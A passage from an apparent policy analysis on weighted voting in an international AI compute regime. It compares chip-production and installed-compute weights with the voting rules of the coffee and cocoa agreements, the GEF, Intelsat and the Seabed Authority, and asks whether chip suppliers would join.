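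Sastry and colleagues think that it would be extremely difficult for China to build a supply chain without American involvement, but that doing so could reduce other countries' ability to govern AI through compute. An excluded state that built its own supply chain would have less reason to join the regime, and unless it joined, the regime would not control its chips.

Other importing states are mostly building different parts of the industry. In February 2024, India approved a factory planned by Tata Electronics and Taiwan's Powerchip, but it is meant to make chips several generations behind those used to train leading AI models. Bean describes plans for chip packaging and mineral processing in an American-backed industrial corridor in the Philippines, though agreements with private companies were still incomplete. Such projects can create jobs and give a country some leverage, but they would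 bring few votes if the regime counted only fabrication of advanced AI chips.

Data centres are faster to build and would bring votes under an installed-compute formula, but they do not make a country independent because the owner has to keep buying chips. The November rule could also make it harder for importers to design their own chips. Foundries, which make chips for other companies, now have fewer ways to show that a customer's advanced chip falls outside the controls. The stricter terms apply to designers in places where AI chips need a licence, which appear to include the five newly listed countries.

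### Whether a weighted vote would restrain suppliers

Because suppliers can already refuse exports, a weighted vote might give importers more influence than they have now. Suppose a treaty allowed exports to all members unless the regime voted to restrict them. If a restriction needed 85 percent of the votes, and votes were allocated by the location of compute, the United States would need another 13 percentage points. If China opposed the restriction, the United States would need 13 of the remaining 18 points. Importing states could then bargain over the terms, which they could not do when the Commerce Department issued its November rule.

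A lower threshold would remove most of this benefit. If its full 72 percent counted, the United States could pass a restriction alone under a simple majority rule, or even a 70 percent threshold. The vote would then restrain the other suppliers but not the United States, and those suppliers might have to enforce a decision they had opposed.

Critics could reply that such a vote would make the suppliers' control lawful and harder to contest. China challenged American chip controls at the World Trade Organization in December 2022, but a state that had joined a compute regime would have a weaker case against a restriction adopted under rules it had accepted. Other suppliers might also have to observe the restriction, leaving the state with nowhere else to buy.

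Making restrictions international could also make them harder to end. The United States abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule within months because its own government changed its mind. If the rule had been part of a treaty that needed an 85 percent majority to amend, any member with more than 15 percent of the votes could have kept it in place. To end it, companies and importing states would have had to persuade several governments instead of one.

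The case for weighted voting is therefore strong only if suppliers give up their power to refuse exports individually and no supplier can pass a restriction alone. Otherwise, importers would accept new obligations while suppliers could still restrict exports on their own. Suppliers have little reason to agree to these conditions unless they get something in return, such as reliable inspections or a promise that importers will not resell chips to excluded states.

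### Production weights and installed-compute weights

Voting by chip production would shut importers out more completely at the start. An importing state could buy 40 percent of the world's new chips and still earn no votes, because it had not made them. For the same reason, giving more chips to suppliers would not increase their votes. A slower feedback could arise if the regime's members voted on exports of lithography machines and other equipment, since these help determine which countries can build advanced factories.

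Outdated weights would be the greater danger under this formula. Production usually moves slowly because factories take a long time to build, but once production had moved, the original producers could use a veto to keep their votes. The United States would also be unlikely to accept a formula that gave Taiwan most of the votes, especially since American export controls already apply to advanced chips that Taiwanese factories make with American technology.

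Weighting votes by installed compute would give chip importers a faster way to gain influence. A country with money, electricity and access to chips could build data centres without first creating a chip industry. Because the world's stock of compute is growing so quickly, that country's share could rise within a year or two. But whoever controlled access to new chips could prevent this, either through a vote in the regime or through national export licences.

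This formula would mainly entrench the United States, which has the largest stock of compute and extensive control over other countries' access to more. It would not entrench today's suppliers as a group, because it would give little credit for lithography machines or chip factories. Importing states would have better prospects under installed-compute weights than under production weights, provided they had a secure right to buy new chips.

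## Voting rules that give importing states a share of control

Some international organisations give the buyers of a product, or their poorer members, more control than they would get from contribution alone. The earlier five-member example shows what these organisations' rules would do for importing states. Suppliers A, B and C have 40, 20 and 15 votes, and importers D and E have 15 and 10. Under a simple majority, A and B together can decide everything without an importer's vote.

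### Coffee and cocoa: equal votes for sellers and buyers

Commodity agreements usually give exporting and importing countries the same number of votes, however many countries are on each side. Under the International Coffee Organization's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* (2022), each side has 1,000 votes. Every member gets five basic votes, and the rest of its votes depend on its trade over the previous four calendar years, half by volume and half by value. If members cannot reach consensus, a decision needs the support of 70 percent of each side. The agreement's definitions refer to 70 percent of the votes, but its article on decisions refers to 70 percent of the members. If the council counted members, the weights would not affect its decisions.

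The Official Journal of the European Union's *International Cocoa Agreement, 2010, as amended, 2022* (2026) has the same two blocks of 1,000 votes. It weights votes by volume alone, averaged over three years, and requires two-thirds of the votes cast in each block if consensus fails.

Coffee producers had a practical reason to share control with importing countries, whose help they needed to enforce export limits. Bilder, a member of the American delegation, describes the 1962 agreement in *The International Coffee Agreement*. Growers were producing far more coffee than they could sell at a good price, so the agreement limited each country's exports. Importing members enforced the limits by refusing coffee from other members if it lacked a certificate of origin. Without their help, exporters could easily have exceeded their limits.

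Chip suppliers may need similar help. A country that hosts data centres can inspect them and stop the resale of chips to excluded states, which is hard for a supplier to do from abroad. But coffee was in surplus and advanced chips are scarce, so chip suppliers depend less on any one buyer.

Equal voting blocks also cannot force a country to sell. In the late 1980s, Ivory Coast, which grew 29 percent of the world's cocoa, withheld its beans, hoping for higher prices. It also owed the cocoa organisation about $48 million in levies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Price Support Pact Shaky*.

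In the five-member regime, A has 53 percent of the suppliers' votes and D has 60 percent of the importers'. If decisions needed a simple majority on each side, A and D could pass anything together, and B, C and E would have no influence. D would gain a veto, but so would A, because the other four could no longer outvote it. A would give up only the ability to act without D. The smaller suppliers, B and C, and the smaller importer, E, would lose far more than A.

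Requiring two-thirds of the votes on each side, as in the cocoa agreement, would spread power more widely. A would need B or C, and both importers would have to agree. But only 3 of the 32 possible coalitions could pass a decision, compared with 15 under an ordinary majority.

Designers would also have to decide which countries count as exporters and which as importers. The coffee agreement classifies a country by whether it exports more than it imports. By that test the United States would probably be an importer of AI chips, since Taiwan fabricates nearly all the leading ones. Taiwan would then control the exporters' votes and the United States the importers', leaving countries such as Indonesia and Brazil with almost no influence. To protect such countries, a treaty would have to define suppliers by their control of a step in the supply chain, not by customs data. The Netherlands, China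 and South Korea would still be hard to classify.

### The Global Environment Facility: a majority of members and of money

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) pays for environmental projects in developing countries. Its council has 32 seats, of which 16 belong to developing countries, 14 to developed countries and two to central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. The council normally decides by consensus. If that fails, any member can demand a vote, and a decision then needs the support of 60 percent of participating countries, which must together have provided 60 percent of all contributions, according to the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023).

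This rule lets both donors and recipients block decisions. Donors can do so with more than 40 percent of contributions, and recipients with more than 40 percent of members. Donors risk little by accepting the rule, because the GEF distributes money they have chosen to give.

In the five-member regime, a decision would need the support of at least three members who together hold at least 60 votes. A and B have enough votes between them but would need one more country to join them. The four members other than A have exactly 60 votes, so they could act without it. If A had 41 of the 100 votes instead of 40, it would have a veto.

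In a regime that weighted votes by the location of compute, the United States, with 72 percent of the world's compute, would meet the contribution test alone and could block any decision. To pass a decision in a regime of 50 members, though, it would need 29 others. American suppliers would still be protected against unwelcome rules but could no longer impose rules on everyone else.

The GEF counts every contribution since it began, which favours its early donors. Suppose members paid in the same total each year for 30 years, and a new donor then began to provide a quarter of each year's total. After another ten years, the newcomer would account for only about 6 percent of all contributions. A regime that copied the double majority could avoid this bias by counting only recent contributions.

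### Intelsat: votes by use

Intelsat ran a global communications satellite system for its member states from 1964 to 2001. It is the closest of these cases to a dominant supplier giving up control in stages. Forethought, whose proposal for an AGI project borrows from Intelsat, summarises two sets of rules.

The first, in force until 1973, based votes on telephone traffic and guaranteed the United States at least 50.5 percent. If members could not agree unanimously on a major question, a decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, which required support from at least some Europeans. After 60 days, the additional share needed for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent. The United States could get that without the Europeans, so they could delay these decisions but not prevent them.

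From 1973, each member's votes on Intelsat's board depended on its use of the system, but the United States could hold no more than 40 percent of the votes however much it used. A major board decision needed two-thirds of the votes or the support of all but three governors. With more than a third of the votes, the United States could prevent a two-thirds majority alone, but it needed at least three other governors on its side to block the decision entirely.

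Treaty changes also had two routes to approval, requiring either two-thirds of the member states with two-thirds of the investment, or 85 percent of the states regardless of investment. The IMF has nothing like the second route, but it would not have brought the 2010 reform into force quickly, since only 78 percent of IMF members had accepted the amendment by March 2015.

Weighting votes by compute use would help countries that rent compute from data centres abroad. They would earn votes for the computing they bought, even though they owned no chips. But a supplier could still reduce those votes by cutting off their access.

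If the five-member regime adopted Intelsat's first rule, with A in the American position, A would need support from only one of B, C and D to pass a decision, and nobody could pass one without A. A would have more power than under a simple majority. The later rules would leave a leading supplier with much less power, because nearly all the other members, acting together, could pass a decision without it.

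### The Seabed Authority: groups that can block

According to Forethought, the International Seabed Authority's council has four groups: four of the largest consumers of deep-seabed minerals, four of the largest investors in seabed mining, four states that export the same minerals from mines on land, and 24 developing states. Each state has one vote. Important decisions need the support of two-thirds of the council, and a majority of any group can block them. Decisions on how to share the benefits of mining must be unanimous.

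Three of the four large investors acting together can therefore block most decisions, but one alone cannot. A compute regime could create similar groups for chip producers, owners of compute, importing states and developing countries. A country such as the Netherlands, whose firms control one essential step, would have to persuade other suppliers to object with it.

In the five-member regime, with suppliers in one group and importers in the other, any four members could act. A would have no more power than E. The table uses the Banzhaf index to compare the rules.

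| Rule | Coalitions that can act | A (%) | B (%) | C (%) | D (%) | E (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority of all votes | 15 of 32 | 57 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| Simple majority on each side | 8 of 32 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Two-thirds on each side | 3 of 32 | 27 | 9 | 9 | 27 | 27 |
| 60% of members and 60% of votes | 12 of 32 | 38 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| A plus 12.5 votes (early Intelsat) | 14 of 32 | 70 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
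| Four of five members (Seabed Authority) | 6 of 32 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The GEF's rule is the best at giving importers influence while still letting the regime act. It gives the two importers 31 percent of the power, up from 17 percent under a simple majority, and 12 coalitions can still pass a decision. Requiring two-thirds on each side gives importers more power, but mostly to block decisions, which would help them only if exports were allowed by default.

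### Recalculating votes automatically

The international coffee and cocoa agreements contain a formula for recalculating members' votes every year from trade statistics, so a large member that would lose votes cannot block the update as it could at the IMF.

The coffee agreement averages quantities over four years to smooth out good and bad harvests. The same method would do little to smooth sudden changes in a compute regime if the stock of compute grew 3.3-fold a year, because the latest year would make up about 70 percent of the four-year total. Averaging each country's annual shares would smooth them more, but countries with rising shares would gain votes more slowly.

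Even with automatic updates, members can still dispute how things are measured. Coffee officials convert processed coffee into its equivalent weight in raw beans, much as researchers convert different chips into H100-equivalents. One kilogram of soluble coffee counts as 2.6 kilograms of raw beans. At a meeting in February 2026, Brazil's delegate questioned a planned review of these conversion factors and its effect on members' payments, according to the International Coffee Organization's *Report on the 11th meeting of the Working Group* (2026). Papua New Guinea's delegate pointed out that the factor for soluble coffee dated from the 1970s and might be obsolete. A chip unit such as the H100-equivalent could become obsolete within a few years.

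The formula is also much harder to change than the data. The Council of the EU notes that the 2022 coffee agreement revises how members' votes and payments are calculated, but the agreement had not taken effect by March 2026. The founders of a compute regime should therefore expect to keep their first formula for a long time, even if the data in it change every year.

Recalculating votes is also easier when a larger share does not require a large payment. Members of the coffee agreement pay only toward a small administrative budget, which is far less than an IMF quota. A compute regime that required members to hand over chips would be closer to the IMF, so a legislature might resist an automatic increase in what its country owed.

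### Lowering the threshold for new weights

If changing voting weights required a smaller majority than other treaty amendments, a single large member would be less able to block the change. The World Bank's main lending arm has a similar rule. According to Forethought, an increase in its capital needs only 75 percent of the votes, so the United States cannot block one alone, though it can block a charter amendment alone. US agreement to a capital increase still matters in practice because the United States is the largest shareholder.

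If changing the weights in the five-member regime needed 60 votes, A could no longer stop the other four from reducing its share. But A and B also have 60 votes together, so they could raise their own shares by reducing the importers' shares. The lower threshold would be safer if members could use it only to apply the agreed formula to new data, and needed a larger majority to change the formula.

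### Taking effect without every legislature

Like the IMF's 2010 reform, the 1962 coffee agreement had to wait for Congress, but governments found a way around the delay. The US Senate approved the agreement 69 to 20 in May 1963, but Congress still had to pass a law to enforce it. Exporters and importers wanted the agreement working by October, when the coffee year began.

Governments could count towards the treaty's entry into force by giving notice that they intended to ratify. Bilder recounts that the United States gave notice in June but said it would not take on obligations requiring the new law until Congress had acted. This brought the importing countries that counted to 78.5 percent of world imports, just short of the 80 percent required. Sweden ratified on 1 July, and the agreement took effect provisionally among 37 countries.

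A compute regime could use this method for changes in votes, which would not normally require a member to change its domestic law. The method would be less useful for export limits or inspections, which a government could not carry out without legal authority. The regime could go further by having legislatures approve the recalculation formula along with the original treaty, so that they would not need to approve each new set of shares.

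Other organisations change the consequences of delay:

- Under the 2022 coffee agreement, members with two-thirds of the votes on each side can bring an amendment into force for everyone. A member that has not accepted it by the deadline has to leave, unless the council decides otherwise.
- The Common Fund for Commodities, which finances commodity projects, adopted amendments due to take effect after 13 months, subject to a further treaty provision. Extending that period takes a highly qualified majority, whereas the IMF can extend its deadline for consent by a simple one.
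- The GEF does not require national ratification of amendments. Its assembly of all participants approves them by consensus, and then the World Bank and two UN agencies adopt them. The GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* lists amendments from five of its first seven assemblies.

The GEF's consensus method is quick once everyone agrees. The August 2023 assembly considered a set of amendments, and the UN Environment Assembly's *Amendments to the Instrument* (2024) followed about six months later. But any country can object, so consensus would be a poor way to take votes from a member that wanted to keep them.

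The threat to remove countries that do not accept an amendment is also limited, because it works only against members whose votes are not needed to pass it. The EU has 66.6 percent of the importers' votes for bringing the new coffee agreement into force, just under the two-thirds required. If amendments used similar weights, none could pass without the EU, so the EU could never be forced to leave. A compute regime would have the same problem with the United States, and would lose most of the world's compute if it removed the country.

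The new coffee agreement shows how long ratification can take when a large member is slow. Governments adopted the text in June 2022. By 24 March 2026, countries with 28.3 percent of the exporters' votes and 16.7 percent of the importers' had completed their procedures, according to the International Coffee Organization (2026). The EU had not yet signed, although the Council of the EU's *Decisione (UE) 2026/1172 del Consiglio* (2026) had dealt with signature a month earlier. The EU's delegate expected ratification by the end of the year, and the European Parliament's *International Coffee Agreement 2022* notes that Parliament must also consent.

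Brazil, with 27.4 percent of the exporters' votes, had signed the new coffee agreement but not ratified it. The agreement would reduce Brazil's payments, and a Senate committee approved it only in August 2026, according to Senado Notícias' *Acordo atualiza regras do setor cafeeiro e reduz contribuição do Brasil* (2026). In the meantime, members have extended the 2007 agreement until February 2028.

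Giving buyers and sellers equal votes does not speed up ratification, which can be slow even when hardly anyone objects. Members of the International Cocoa Agreement agreed their amendments in September 2022, but the European Parliament's consent, by 601 votes to 13, came in a 2026 procedure (HowTheyVote.eu, *International Cocoa Agreement*).

### Capping one member's votes

A cap on votes limits one member's dominance and can stop its votes from growing with its share of the chips. The cocoa agreement limits a country to 400 of the 1,000 votes on its side and redistributes the excess, but it exempts the EU and groups of countries that join as one member. The coffee agreement only bars a member from holding two-thirds or more of the votes on its side.

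These caps prevent one country from passing decisions alone, but they are too high to remove its veto. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, a member with 40 percent can block it. To prevent this, the cap could be no higher than one-third, or 15 percent if decisions needed 85 percent of the votes.

Redistributing the votes above a cap can leave a smaller member powerless. On the suppliers' side of the five-member regime, a 40 percent cap meant to restrain A would lower its share from 53 percent and raise B's to about 34 percent and C's to about 26. Any two suppliers could then decide for their side under a simple majority. But under a two-thirds rule, A and C together would fall just short, so every decision would need both A and B, and C's vote would never change the result.

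A cap on American votes would also help China. If votes followed the location of compute and the United States were capped at 40 percent, the other members would share the remaining 60 percent in proportion to their compute. China's share would rise from 10 to about 21 percent. Congress would probably notice, given recent proposals to restrict China's votes at the IMF.

### What these changes would do to chip allocation

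| Rule for changing weights | Problem it addresses | Effect on who gets chips |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic recalculation | Members blocking an update | None |
| Lower threshold for reweighting | One large member's veto | None |
| Taking effect without every legislature | Delay in one country after agreement | None |
| Cap on one member's votes | One member's dominance | Indirect; suppliers can still vote together |

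The first three rules keep votes up to date with a measure that suppliers may still control. In the earlier allocation example, annual recalculation did not stop suppliers from voting themselves most of the new chips, and a 40 percent cap on each supplier would not have stopped them either if they had acted together.

Equal blocks would stop that feedback inside the regime, because importers would always have half the votes and could reject an allocation that favoured suppliers. The GEF's rule would also help if importers made up more than 40 percent of the members. Neither rule would restrain a supplier that kept the right to refuse exports on its own.

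An older wheat agreement could be a model for tying votes to supply. It gave exporters as a group 1,000 votes and importers another 1,000, and split each group's votes among its members in proportion to the quantities they had guaranteed to sell or buy. Under this rule, a chip supplier would gain votes by promising to sell more and lose votes to other suppliers by promising less. The incentive would disappear if all the suppliers cut their promises together, so importers would still need a guaranteed minimum supply.

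### Whether suppliers would join

Powerful states have accepted some of these rules and rejected others. By the end of November 1962, exporters with more than 95 percent of world coffee exports and importers with more than 94 percent of imports had signed the coffee agreement. The signatories included Brazil, which grew about half of the world's coffee, and the United States, which accounted for about half of all imports. American senators worried about higher prices, but Bilder attributes the agreement's approval largely to its importance for relations with Latin America.

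American support did not last. *Commodity Agreements*, an archived page from the US trade representative's office, describes the United States as a participant in the coffee agreement, but the country is listed only among those invited to observe the meeting that adopted the 2022 text.

According to Forethought, the United States could have built a satellite system alone, but it gave up some control to get the public relations benefits of an international organisation. It began with a guaranteed majority at Intelsat and later accepted the 40 percent limit. It had no guaranteed majority at the Seabed Authority, and Forethought still listed it as a non-member in January 2026.

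Four organisations are too few to establish a rule, but they weaken the claim that suppliers would never share control. Suppliers have shared it when they needed other countries' cooperation or kept a strong position at the start. The United States needs partners less in AI than it did in satellites, because a communications network becomes more useful as more countries connect to it, while an American data centre works just as well without foreign members. Its best reason to join would be to get importing states' help with inspections and stopping smuggling, which they can refuse to give.

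An offer modelled on Intelsat might therefore have the best chance of acceptance. The United States could start with a veto or a guaranteed majority, and the original treaty would set a date for a cap on its share of the votes to take effect. If the cap were left to later negotiations, the United States could use its early votes to block it.

The smaller suppliers might be harder to satisfy. Requiring separate majorities of suppliers and importers would take little power from A but could leave B and C with no influence. The GEF's rule would remove any veto A had with 40 percent of the votes and give B and C slightly more power than a simple majority would. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would therefore have good reason to reject separate majorities, even if the United States found that rule easiest to accept.
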